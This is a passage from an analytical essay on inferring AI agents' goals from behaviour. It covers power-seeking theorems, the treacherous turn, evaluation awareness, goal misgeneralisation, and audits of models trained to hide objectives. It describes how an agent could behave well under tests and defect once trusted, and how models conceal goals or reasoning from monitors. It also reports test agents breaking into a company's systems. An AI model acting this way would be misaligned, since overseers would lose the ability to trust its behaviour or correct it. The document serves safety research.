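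Now consider two agents that are indifferent to h. Both care about regions A and B, but one gives more weight to A and the other to B. Both strip h, so an observer who sees only h can't tell them apart. An observer who sees A and B may be able to, because the agents have reason to spend their energy in different places. Even the observer who sees only h learns something about their goals, because an agent that gave h enough weight would have filled it with 1s.

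Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their agent is more or less omniscient, and that their model may not help much in predicting which strategies a limited agent would find. The model also treats the agent as separate from its environment, which makes the agent's survival awkward to represent.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, describes a later model by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). In this model an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. As Thorstad presents it, the power of a state s is:

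(1 − γ)/γ × average of [best value obtainable from s − R(s)]

The average covers all the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s), the reward for being in s, leaves only what the agent can still achieve, and the fraction at the front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues prove that one state has at least as much power as another for "most" reward functions if its options include a copy of the other's, with only the states' names changed. They define "most" by swapping the rewards between states in every possible way and counting how many of these arrangements favour each state. They also prove that, under certain conditions, moving towards the larger set of options is more often optimal. Shutting down usually leads to a single state that the agent can't leave, so most arrangements favour avoiding shutdown.

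Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a room with 99 places to settle. It cares only about where it ends up, and each of the 100 final states is equally likely to be its favourite. It therefore enters the room with probability 0.99. If it does, we can rule out only shutdown as its favourite, which gives us about 0.01 bits of information. If it shuts down instead, we learn its favourite and gain 6.6 bits. But we also learn the favourite of an agent that enters the room once it settles somewhere, so convergence only delays the evidence here.

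### Do the theorems show that agents seek power?

Thorstad argues that the theorems don't support the common conclusion that advanced AI systems are likely to seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He separates three claims: that power would help agents achieve their goals, that agents are likely to pursue it, and that they are likely to pursue it to a catastrophic degree. For example, money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law.

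He also objects that Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't explain why designers would give the region where people live a low weight. In both models, he argues, the agents are clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to respond to the reasons against doing so. He adds that we can't learn much about a particular agent by counting arrangements of rewards. For example, someone who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Under most ways of rearranging the moral values of these acts, helping her would not be the best one, but this is no reason to expect a decent person to mug her.

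Thorstad's Dreamland Problem shows how much the counting depends on the way we describe the options. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If we replaced shutdown in the room example with 901 ways of sleeping, there would be 1,000 final states, and an agent equally likely to favour any of them would choose sleep about 90% of the time. We could reply that a sensible agent would value all kinds of sleep equally, but then we would be making an assumption about what the agent wants as well as counting states.

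In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are a random sample of all possible desires. He counts the agent as biased towards an action if it has a better than 1/*n* chance of choosing that action from *n* options. He finds three such biases: towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires and having more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. For example, an agent whose only goal is to deliver milk as soon as possible would only delay the delivery by stopping to gather resources.

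One possible reply is that random desires can make any two complete plans equally likely and still favour a particular first step. If 90 of 100 equally likely plans begin with buying timber, the agent buys timber 90% of the time. Gallow accepts part of this, as his third bias comes from some early actions leaving more plans open. But such plans may also leave more to chance, and his first bias is against plans that do. When a critic proposed a long decision in which technology would make later actions more effective, Gallow replied that he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

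In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a more limited version of convergence. He measures an agent's power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. If one option offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first option extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. But Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict such choices in every case, because different goals require different kinds of power.

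In one proof, an agent chooses between two abilities that affect which of ten outcomes occurs. The first lets it eliminate one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it give one outcome a probability of 3/12 and leaves the other nine at 1/12 each. An agent that would be happy with any outcome but one does better with the first ability, which guarantees it a good outcome, while the second gives it an 11/12 chance. If only one outcome is good, the agent does better with the second ability, which gives it a 3/12 chance of that outcome instead of 1/9. An observer who sees which ability the agent chooses therefore learns something about what kind of goal it has.

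### If agents seek power less often

If the critics are right, agents' behaviour may be better evidence of their goals. If 99% of possible goals favour the same choice, seeing an agent make it rules out only 1% of them, whereas if the goals divide evenly between two choices, seeing either one rules out half. Gallow's standard allows large differences of this kind, because even a 2% chance of choosing one action out of 100 counts as a bias.

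To put numbers on Thorstad's bank example, suppose an honest person would rob a bank with probability 0.001 and a ruthless one with probability 0.3. A robbery would then be strong evidence of ruthlessness, because a ruthless person is 300 times as likely to commit one. But both would accept a salary, so we learn almost nothing from seeing someone go to work. Similarly, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to states, which may seek power without destroying all their competitors. If an agent stops gathering resources when gathering more would harm others, we learn something about its goals that we can't learn from what it gathers harmlessly.

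The evidential problem therefore doesn't depend on the strong claim that most agents would seize power, because an observer comparing two particular goals doesn't need to know how agents with other goals would behave. A crosser and a decorator both need timber, even if most conceivable agents don't. But we can't establish from first principles that a given pair of goals will lead to the same behaviour. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) suggests that the success of some power-seeking arguments may depend heavily on technical assumptions about how a system is built.

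### Preparing for power and having it

How much convergence hides an agent's goal also depends on how much power the agent already has. Suppose an agent's resources double every year that it invests them, for up to 30 years, and it can spend them on its goal at any time. Each unit it spends is worth the same to it. If its yearly discount factor is 0.9, investing one unit for a year is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 units now, so it waits until the growth stops. A crosser and a decorator would both invest everything for 30 years, and an observer could not tell them apart during that time. If the discount factor were 0.4, investing the unit would be worth only 0.8, and either agent would spend at once. When an agent spends therefore shows how patient it is, but an observer has to see what it buys to learn its goal.

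Bostrom describes a much longer period of preparation, in which a superintelligence without rivals could send out self-copying probes to gather resources in every direction until the expansion of the universe put the rest out of reach. A very wide range of goals would give it a reason to do so. He adds that an agent that wants only digits of π might cooperate with people while this helps it calculate more digits, and turn on people as soon as it expected to calculate more by destroying them. The agent doesn't have to imitate a friendly one on purpose, since cooperation may be the best way to prepare for both its own goal and a friendly agent's.

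Agents behave most alike during this preparation if they have a good chance of gaining almost complete control. Tarsney argues that convergence predicts behaviour best in that case, because being able to bring about any outcome is at least as useful as any other position, whatever the agent wants. Where many agents compete and none can hope for such control, seeking power usually means giving up something else, such as a quiet life, and what an agent is willing to give up can be evidence of its goal.

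As Mill pointed out, an agent that already has unlimited power doesn't need means, so it doesn't need to prepare. Shared subgoals therefore don't hide its goal, but observers may still struggle to distinguish what it wanted from by-products.

An observer who doesn't know the limits of an agent's capabilities may not know whether it is still preparing to pursue its goal. A builder that keeps filling warehouses with timber may be planning a bridge larger than anyone has imagined, or it may already have all the power it needs and want timber for its own sake.

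## What can be learned from an agent that may know it is observed?

A builder that knows it is being watched may hide its purpose deliberately, unlike one that obscures it unintentionally by stockpiling timber. Suppose a landowner hires builders to bridge the river and dismisses any that waste time on carving. In the earlier invented figures, a crosser builds a plain plank bridge with probability 0.6 and a decorator does so with probability 0.1, so a plain bridge favours crossing by 6 to 1. Those figures are for builders that don't care what the landowner thinks. If a decorator wants to keep its job, it might also build a plain bridge with probability 0.6, which would reduce the ratio to 1 to 1.

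The likelihood now depends on one more thing:

P(O | goal, ability, what the agent believes about the observer)

If the landowner found the figure of 0.1 by watching decorators from a hiding place, she can't use it for a decorator that can see her. Amin and Singh's experiments have the same weakness, because an agent that expects the experimenter to act on its choices may choose whatever will get it treated the way it wants.

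### When behaviour separates agents

Economists study this problem as signalling. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considers an employer who, before hiring, can see how much education applicants have but not how productive they are. He calls education a signal because applicants can change it at a cost. Features they can't change, such as age, are indices. A signal separates productive applicants from unproductive ones only if it costs the unproductive ones more. If it costs everyone the same, they all make the same choice.

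In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. An amount y of education costs the first group y and the second group y/2, and it makes nobody more productive. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else, so applicants get either exactly y* or none.

- The less productive workers stay away if 1 > 2 − y*, which means y* > 1.
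- The more productive workers get the education if 2 − y*/2 > 1, which means y* < 2.

Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups. If the employer requires only 0.8, both groups get the education, and if she requires 2.5, neither does. In both cases the groups pool, meaning that they behave alike, so she learns nothing from their education.

Only the difference in cost separates the groups, so raising the cost for everyone doesn't help. Suppose the less productive workers lower their cost of study to c per unit. The requirement must now lie between 1/c and 2. That range is 1.33 to 2 at c = 0.75 and 1.82 to 2 at c = 0.55, and at c = 0.5 no requirement separates the groups.

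The landowner's problem is similar. A plain bridge costs a crosser nothing, while a decorator has to give up the carving it wanted. Suppose each carved bridge is worth 1 to the decorator, its discount factor is 0.9, and the landowner watches the first n bridges and then leaves it alone for good. If it carves straight away, it gets 1 and loses the job. If it waits, it gets:

0.9ⁿ × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.9ⁿ × 10

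Waiting is better for the decorator as long as n is 21 or less, so the landowner would need a trial of at least 22 bridges to expose it. If its discount factor were 0.99, it would wait through a trial of up to 458 bridges.

The landowner could also keep making unannounced visits indefinitely. If the wage is good enough, a decorator would then build plain bridges for its whole career. She would get the bridges she wanted but never learn whether the builder had wanted to carve them. Supervision that controls behaviour well can make that behaviour useless as evidence of a goal.

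### What ten compliant acts are worth

Suppose an observer approves of one particular goal, and an agent with that goal always complies with the observer's wishes. How strongly a record of compliance favours the approved goal depends on how an agent with a different goal would behave. These are invented cases:

| Behaviour of an agent with a different goal | Ratio after 1 compliant act | After 10 | After 100 |
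|---|---|---|---|
| Complies half the time, independently | 2 | 1,024 | About 10³⁰ |
| Decides once, with even odds, to comply always or never | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Always complies | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, ten compliant acts have a probability of 1/2¹⁰ under the different goal, which gives the ratio of 1,024. In the second row, only the first act is evidence, as with the builder that decided once to buy ten loads of timber. Counting the ten acts as independent would overstate the evidence by a factor of 512.

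Observers rarely know which row applies. Suppose 99% of agents with a different goal belong in the first row and 1% in the last. The probability of ten compliant acts under a different goal is then 0.99/1,024 + 0.01, or about 0.011, and the ratio is 91. The ratio can never exceed 100, however long the observer watches, because 1% of agents with a different goal always comply. These agents also make up a growing share of the agents with a different goal that have complied every time so far, reaching about 91% after ten acts.

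Bad behaviour is still informative. If an agent with the approved goal breaks a rule by mistake once in 1,000 acts, a single violation favours a different goal by almost 500 to 1 in this mixed population. Tests can therefore remove careless agents quickly, even when they provide little evidence about careful ones.

### Does imitation get cheaper as ability grows?

Imitation takes skill, and a clumsy decorator may misjudge what the landowner approves of, carve a railing out of habit or fail to notice that she is there. A more able agent makes fewer of these mistakes. It may also be able to change features that a weaker agent can't, which turns those features from what Spence calls indices into signals. An accent, for example, is good evidence of where someone grew up only if they can't put on another one. An observer who doesn't know the limits of an agent's abilities can't be sure that any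 feature is an index.

However, some of the sacrifices that imitation requires come from the agent's goal and not from any lack of skill. If the landowner asks a decorator to burn its best carvings, it loses something it values, however clever it is. An able agent may even lose more by waiting, because it could be making finer things in the meantime. But its gain from being trusted also grows with its ability. If the decorator with a discount factor of 0.9 could carve ten bridges at a time once it was left alone, it would wait through 43 supervised bridges instead of 21. A test that demands a sacrifice separates agents only if the sacrifice is greater than the gain they expect later, and an observer who doesn't know the limit of an agent's ability can't put a limit on that gain.

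A perfect optimiser never makes mistakes, so an observer can't expose it by waiting for one. But an agent that can bring about any outcome doesn't need to earn anyone's trust. If a builder that could carve every bridge in the world leaves them all plain, it probably doesn't want them carved, unless it cares about what the landowner believes for some other reason. Imitating an agent with different goals is most useful to an agent that is skilled enough to do it well but still needs the observer's approval. An observer who doesn't know the limits of an agent's abilities can't tell whether it fits that description.

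### The treacherous turn

Bostrom made a version of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (Danaher, 2015) presents it as a reply to an obvious proposal for making AI safe. Developers would keep a new system in a closed, simulated environment, watch how it behaved in many realistic situations and release it only after it had behaved well for long enough. Bostrom answers that a sufficiently intelligent system with unfriendly goals might behave well to get released, and reveal its goals only when people could no longer stop it. He calls this change a treacherous turn.

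As a claim about evidence, this means that good behaviour by a weak system has about the same probability whether its goals are friendly or unfriendly:

P(behaves well while weak | friendly) ≈ P(behaves well while weak | unfriendly and able to plan ahead)

A likelihood ratio near 1 leaves the odds about where they were, so good behaviour in tests doesn't imply that a system is probably unfriendly. Someone who had good reason to trust the system before the tests can go on trusting it. The claim also covers only systems that can plan ahead and expect a better opportunity later, so tests would still catch an unfriendly system that was impulsive or short-sighted.

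A treacherous turn doesn't require deceit. *Treacherous Turn*, a page on the Alignment Forum, explains that a weak agent may prefer to cooperate, like the one that wanted digits of π. In another of Bostrom's examples, a system has the goal of making its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers and earning money, but later it finds that it can put electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Its goal is the same throughout. As with the builders who behaved alike until somebody closed the far bank, the difference between the agents' goals shows in their behaviour only when their options change. Testers can't easily give a system a real chance to overpower them, so they can't safely observe the behaviour they most want to predict.

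### Danaher's comparison with sceptical theism

Danaher argues that Bostrom's reply has the same structure as sceptical theism. Sceptical theists deny that seemingly pointless suffering is good evidence of pointless suffering, and Bostrom likewise denies that seemingly benevolent behaviour is good evidence of benevolence. Both appeal to an agent whose plans are far beyond our understanding.

Critics say that sceptical theism has absurd consequences. A believer who finds an injured child in a wood, for example, couldn't know whether helping would frustrate some greater good. Danaher asks whether the treacherous turn has similar costs, and sets out this argument:

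1. If an idea commits us to absurd beliefs, we ought to abandon or revise it.
2. The treacherous turn commits us to absurd beliefs.
3. So we ought to abandon or revise it.

Danaher gives two reasons for the second premise. First, engineers routinely infer a machine's future behaviour from its past behaviour, and this has worked reasonably well. Bostrom's argument would make them doubt such inferences about any AI, especially since he allows that a system might hide its abilities as well as its goals. Danaher suggests that, for all we know, Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing program Watson might already be biding its time. Second, the treacherous turn looks like Hume's doubt about induction, applied only to AI. Hume argued that past sunrises can't prove that the sun will rise tomorrow, and we rightly ignore this in everyday life.

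Danaher also considers the opposite argument. If Bostrom is right to take these possibilities seriously, he may not be worried enough, and people should shut down AI research and hope that no existing system has passed the threshold. Danaher doesn't decide between the two arguments. He thinks we first have to settle how much a merely possible scenario should influence what we believe and do.

The comparison with Hume is the weaker of his two reasons. Hume's doubt applies to every regularity and gives no particular reason to expect the next case to differ, whereas the treacherous turn gives one, because the agent has something to gain by behaving differently once it is trusted. A shopkeeper who has never seen a new cashier steal can doubt that the cashier is honest when alone without doubting that the sun will rise. This kind of doubt applies only to an agent that can recognise when behaving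 well is to its advantage and can act on that for long enough, and few people would have said that Watson could.

Kaj Sotala raised a similar objection. Danaher's summary of the paper for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies reports Sotala's view that we could be fairly confident no existing project had crossed the threshold, because we know a lot about how such systems work. Danaher concedes that he pushed the point too far, but he still suspects that nobody knows what to look for when a system first becomes able to deceive, so developers could build such a system without noticing.

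Sotala's reply points to an important difference between the two cases. An AI's builders know what data they trained it on, which behaviour they rewarded and how similar systems turned out, while theists have no comparable record of how God came to have his goals. The builders' evidence affects the odds before any test begins, so test results with a likelihood ratio of 1 don't cancel it. If the builders have good grounds for putting the probability of a dangerous goal at 1%, it will still be 1% after ten uninformative tests. But those tests can't give them a probability if they had no grounds for one beforehand.

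Danaher, however, concludes that scepticism may be more justified about an AI than about God, because if God made everything, then everything we see is some evidence of what he wants, whereas testers see an AI mostly in an environment they designed. The behavioural evidence about the AI is narrower, but the evidence as a whole is not necessarily weaker, since the builders can also look at how they made the system.

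The two kinds of sceptic also respond differently to apparent evidence of bad intentions. A sceptical theist can say that any evil serves some unknown good. A believer in the treacherous turn can still treat a violation as strong evidence against an AI, because an AI that wants people to trust it has a reason to look better than it is but usually no reason to look worse. This makes the position less like the sceptical theist's than Danaher's comparison suggests.

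Danaher's argument for shutting down AI research depends not only on the treacherous turn but also on how probable a dangerous goal was to begin with and how much is at stake. He allows that an infinitesimal risk of human extinction needn't be taken seriously, while one of 5% or 10% may be enough. The possibility of a treacherous turn implies that good behaviour won't lower this risk much, but it doesn't establish how large the risk is.

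### What passing a test establishes

In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) states the problem as a theorem about tests of AI systems. An evaluation regime is a test procedure that lets the observer see a finite set of interaction histories, which are sequences of inputs and responses. A hypothesis about the agent, such as a reward function, a ranking of outcomes or a set of rules, specifies how the agent would behave in every possible history.

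The agent may also have a cue, meaning any information correlated with whether it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro calls an agent evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on such a cue. An agent can meet this definition without understanding that it is being tested, for example if it has come to rely on a feature common to all the tests.

The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The observer sees the agent's behaviour only in a finite set of histories.
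2. The hypotheses include some under which the agent's policy can depend on the cue.
3. At least two different hypotheses predict the same behaviour in all the tested histories but different behaviour elsewhere.

It concludes that no test using that regime can tell these two hypotheses apart. The proof multiplies the probabilities of the agent's responses in each tested history. Both hypotheses assign the same probabilities to those responses, so they assign the same probability to every possible set of results. Compliance therefore identifies only a class of hypotheses, much like the sets of reward functions that Skalse and colleagues describe.

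Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents crossing a grid that contains deadly lava. In the test layouts, guardrails always surround the bridge, while in deployment they are present only half the time. One agent always avoids the lava. Another takes the safe path when it sees plenty of guardrails and a risky short cut when it doesn't. Over 100,000 runs in each setting, their failure rates were:

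| Agent | In tests | In deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Depends on guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

More runs with guardrails would never have separated these agents, because every test shared a feature that the second agent could use. If the observer had removed the guardrails from half the test layouts, ten runs would have exposed that agent more than 99.8% of the time. The problem is easy to correct once the observer knows which feature the tests share.

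He also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to give one harmless label when told it was under evaluation and another when told it was deployed. After about 1,500 training examples, the model gave the intended label on every new prompt when the instructions were worded as in training. When they were reworded, it did so in only 459 of 2,880 cases and gave no valid label in about two thirds of cases. When it did give a valid label, it almost always gave the one for evaluation, even if the instructions described deployment.

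This shows that ordinary training can produce a model whose behaviour depends on a cue, and that a preference for simple policies during training won't reliably prevent it. It doesn't show how often such models arise when nobody intends them to. The examples taught the switch explicitly, so anyone who read the training data would have known about it. That supports the reply to Danaher that builders can have evidence about an agent's origin that its behaviour doesn't provide. The model was also a poor imitator, since changing the wording was enough to disrupt it.

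### How much follows from the assumptions alone?

Most of the theorem's conclusion is already in its third assumption. If two hypotheses agree on everything the observer sees, the observer can't tell them apart. The proof would also work for an agent that had no cue and no idea that anyone was watching, or for any machine that engineers test on only some of its possible inputs. Santos-Grueiro presents the result as a conditional limit rather than a universal impossibility, and notes that it may fail if we restrict the possible policies severely enough.

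An agent that can tell when it is being tested can defeat the usual remedy for finite evidence, which is to test a random sample of situations. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of the situations it will meet, and the observer tests it on 1,000 of them chosen at random. If it can't tell tests from real use, it has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing them all. An observer who sees it pass can therefore be confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 1% of cases, though this doesn't prove that it never does. If the agent can recognise every test and behaves well in all of them, it is certain to pass, and the observer learns nothing from the sample about how it behaves in real use.

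Santos-Grueiro cites earlier studies reporting that language models sometimes adapt their behaviour to assessment settings. How much difference this can make depends on how well the agent can tell a test from real use, and he proves a bound:

difference in behaviour ≤ √(2 × information the cue gives about whether this is a test)

An agent's ability to tell tests from deployment limits how much the probability of any kind of response can differ between them. Suppose tests and deployment are equally common, and a cue lets the agent guess correctly 60% of the time in each. The probability can then differ by at most about 20 percentage points. If the agent guesses correctly 51% of the time, the limit is about 2 points, and if the cue tells it nothing, its behaviour must be the same in both. Observers can therefore learn more by making tests more like deployment. But even a 2-point difference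 could matter if the response would be a disaster.

Santos-Grueiro calls tests indispensable for assessing what systems can do and for filtering out clearly incompetent ones, and says they give valid estimates of performance within the tested range. He objects to treating good test results as proof of how a system will behave everywhere, but he denies that good behaviour implies deception.

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) argues that testing a model from the outside can't guarantee that it will stay aligned after an update, because the model has far more parameters than it needs to produce the behaviour that testers see. The argument applies even if the model can't tell when it is being tested.

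To use Santos-Grueiro's bound, an observer has to know how much the agent can learn from its surroundings. He knew this for the agents on the grid because he had programmed them to look at guardrails. When the limit of an agent's capabilities is unknown, the observer can remove every cue people have thought of and still not know whether the agent has found another.

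## What other evidence could decide between goals?

An observer who can't tell how a builder would behave unwatched has to look beyond its behaviour for the independent evidence that Sober asks for. That evidence could come from how the builder came to exist, how it works inside, or the reasons it gives for what it does.

### Where the agent came from

Sober allows that we could make reasonable guesses about the minds of extraterrestrials if they evolved as we did. Natural selection removes creatures that can't feed themselves or avoid injury, so evolved extraterrestrials would probably care about food and safety. We could infer this before seeing anything they had built, so using it to interpret their machines wouldn't be circular. We know of no comparable process that could have shaped the goals of a designer of all living things.

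An agent's origin, even when known, is only a rough guide to its goals. Evolution favours creatures that leave many descendants, but Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that people tend to care more about things like food and love than about maximising their number of descendants. An observer who knew only what evolution had selected for could easily have guessed our goals wrong.

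AI developers choose their systems' training data and rewards, but a system can keep its skills while learning a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. This is called goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate it in experiments. Their systems are small and old now, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses their best-known example, from the video game CoinRun, to explain the problem.

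The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout training, so anyone who relied on the training record would have concluded that the agent's goal was to get the coin.

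Getting the coin, reaching the wall and going right had all earned the same reward during training, much as the crosser and the nature lover had the same best policy at the river. Langosco and colleagues compare this to the ambiguity that Amin and Singh describe in IRL. To test whether the agent was aiming for the wall, they let it pass through the wall, and it kept going right all 114 times.

Since the rewards didn't favour any of these goals, the outcome probably depended on which was easiest to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up substitute goals that rely on simpler features than the intended goal, or that bring rewards more often. In another of their games, an agent that had learned to find a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. An observer who knew that this kind of network relies more on colour than on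 shape could have predicted that choice, so it helps to know how the agent learns as well as what its developers rewarded.

Developers can also change the training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines why ordinary training can miss such rare cases. If the coin is somewhere unusual in 1% of levels, an agent that never gets it there loses only 1% of the average reward, so training to maximise the average may never correct the fault. Training for minimax expected regret instead evaluates an agent on the mix of levels where it falls furthest short of the best possible score. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training nearly maximises average reward, but not when it nearly minimises worst-case regret.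 In simulated grids, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, though they didn't always find the minimax-regret policy.

This remedy works only if the training includes situations in which the two goals lead to different behaviour. A more capable agent has more options, so it is harder to cover them all. Training history may also be weaker evidence about such an agent. A weak agent earns a high reward only if its goal leads it fairly directly to the rewarded behaviour, whereas an agent that understands it is in training could earn the same reward while pursuing almost any goal, just as the decorator builds plain bridges to keep its job.

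### Searching for a hidden goal

If developers can't rely on the training record, they can examine the finished system. Marks and colleagues tested how well this works in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to pursue the objective of exploiting errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to conceal that objective. Teams that didn't know the objective investigated the model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found it.

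The techniques in the game went beyond ordinary conversation. One was to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because a model that has learned to keep a secret as an assistant may still reveal it when writing as someone else.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that played it many times. The agents could talk to the model, search its training data and inspect its internal workings. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, often failing because it fixed on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. Searching the training data and inspecting the model's internals were key to winning, so evidence beyond its behaviour did help. However, Anthropic had also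 used this game while developing the agents, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

AuditBench is a broader test. Sheshadri and colleagues took 14 behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained each into four versions of a language model, making 56 models. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses each time and succeeded if any of them was right.

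| Tools given to the investigator, besides conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second AI writes varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A second AI sets up varied prompts for the model to write as the user | 53.2% |
| A second AI writes varied opening words for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Changing the model's internal state to make it more honest | 22.3% |

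The most effective tools were better at eliciting behaviour rather than examining the models' internals. Internal tools raised the success rate from 40% to 47% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on average on the models with stronger training against confessing. Trying to make the models more honest was counterproductive because they often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on false leads.

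Internal tools sometimes helped. In one set of runs, the investigator noticed a model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts. It succeeded in 8 of 16 after a tool that identifies concepts active inside the model pointed it towards regulation. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 with varied opening words and no internal tools.

These audits were easier than a real one in some ways. Every model had a planted behaviour to find, and Sheshadri and colleagues point out that such narrow training may leave clearer traces than a goal that develops gradually. Some of the behaviours, such as growing more cheerful as a conversation goes on, aren't really goals. The success rate might rise with a stronger investigator or fall with a model that is better at concealment. Averaged across tools, it was 51% on the easiest type of model and 22% on the hardest, although all the models started from the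 same underlying model.

An auditor can also read a component correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. The CoinRun agent had a part called the critic, which estimated how good each situation was. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not the coin was there, and the highest value to being just in front of the wall. An auditor who examined only the critic would have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall, but the agent went through the wall when it could.

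### Recovering what an agent believes

An agent that builds a bridge but never crosses it may not want to cross, or it may think the bridge will collapse. To tell which, an observer needs to know the agent's world model, which is what the agent expects its actions to lead to. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves that an observer can sometimes recover this model from the agent's policy alone.

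We can infer what an agent believes by giving it a choice between two incompatible ways to succeed and observing which one it attempts. The method applies to an agent that accepts many different goals and pursues each with a success rate not too far below the best possible. In an invented example, we ask a builder to make ten bridges. It can succeed by announcing "strong" and having at least eight bridges survive the winter, or by announcing "weak" and having seven or fewer survive. If it announces "strong", and the bridges survive independently of one another, it must expect each bridge to survive with a probability of at least about 0.74. If we then raise the requirement for "strong" to nine and it announces "weak", the probability it expects must also be below about 0.84.

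The recovered model becomes more accurate as the agent fails less often and can achieve longer sequences of subgoals. No model can be recovered from an agent that pursues only immediate results, because such an agent could act optimally without knowing where its actions lead. The proof assumes that the agent can fully observe its environment and that the environment's laws don't change. In simulations, the method still recovered accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average.

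Richens and colleagues present their result as a complement to IRL. IRL infers the goal from the policy and a world model, while their method infers the world model from the policy and the goal. An observer who has only the policy can't use either method. But many AI systems accept instructions, so an observer could learn such a system's world model by setting it tasks, then use that model to interpret what it does when nobody has given it a goal. This would rule out explanations that rely on beliefs the system doesn't hold.

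This is one of the few kinds of evidence that improve as agents become more competent, but it depends on the agent genuinely pursuing the goals it is given. An agent with a goal of its own might make choices that misrepresent its beliefs. Even a perfect account of its beliefs wouldn't identify its goal, since the crosser, the nature lover and the bridge hater all understand the river perfectly and still behave alike there.

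### Stated reasons

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked a real company's systems during a test. The first explanation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, was that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Three outside investigators then spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a second-hand summary, reports that the investigators concluded the agents were trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

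Both motives give an agent a reason to break in, so the break-in itself does little to distinguish them. Developers need to know which explanation is right, because storing the solutions somewhere safer would remove only the first motive. The investigators could study the agents' reasoning and the messages they had exchanged, as well as their conduct. These records also need checking, because 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, according to the summary by noze.

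The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and, for the most serious ones, investigate what motives lay behind them and how training and deployment produced those motives. Investigators could then compare what an agent wrote about its reasons with what its developers had rewarded.

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Suppose that a model with a bad motive reveals it in this text 80% of the time, and a model with a good motive never writes anything suspicious. An innocent-looking chain of thought then favours the good motive by 1/0.2, or 5 to 1. If a model with a bad motive reveals it only 30% of the time, the ratio falls to 1/0.7, or about 1.4 to 1, though an incriminating chain of thought would still be strong evidence of a bad motive.

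In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) calls the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* reports that, according to the model card, Astra shows a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared to earlier models. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's explanation that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. OpenAI tested monitorability both under normal conditions and when it gave the model an incentive to evade monitoring.

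The decline may have happened because a more capable model needs to write less down, as someone good at arithmetic can skip the working. The model might also have learned to leave out what a monitor would look for. We can't tell which from the decline alone, and a comparison between a few models doesn't prove that every more capable system will be harder to monitor. But it does show that developers can't assume this source of evidence will last. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, several OpenAI researchers had co-written a paper the year before in which they called this evidence valuable but "fragile". OpenAI has said that monitoring models' reasoning helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour.

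Another approach is to train the agent to answer honestly and then ask it what its goals are. But people can reward only answers that seem right to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct ones.

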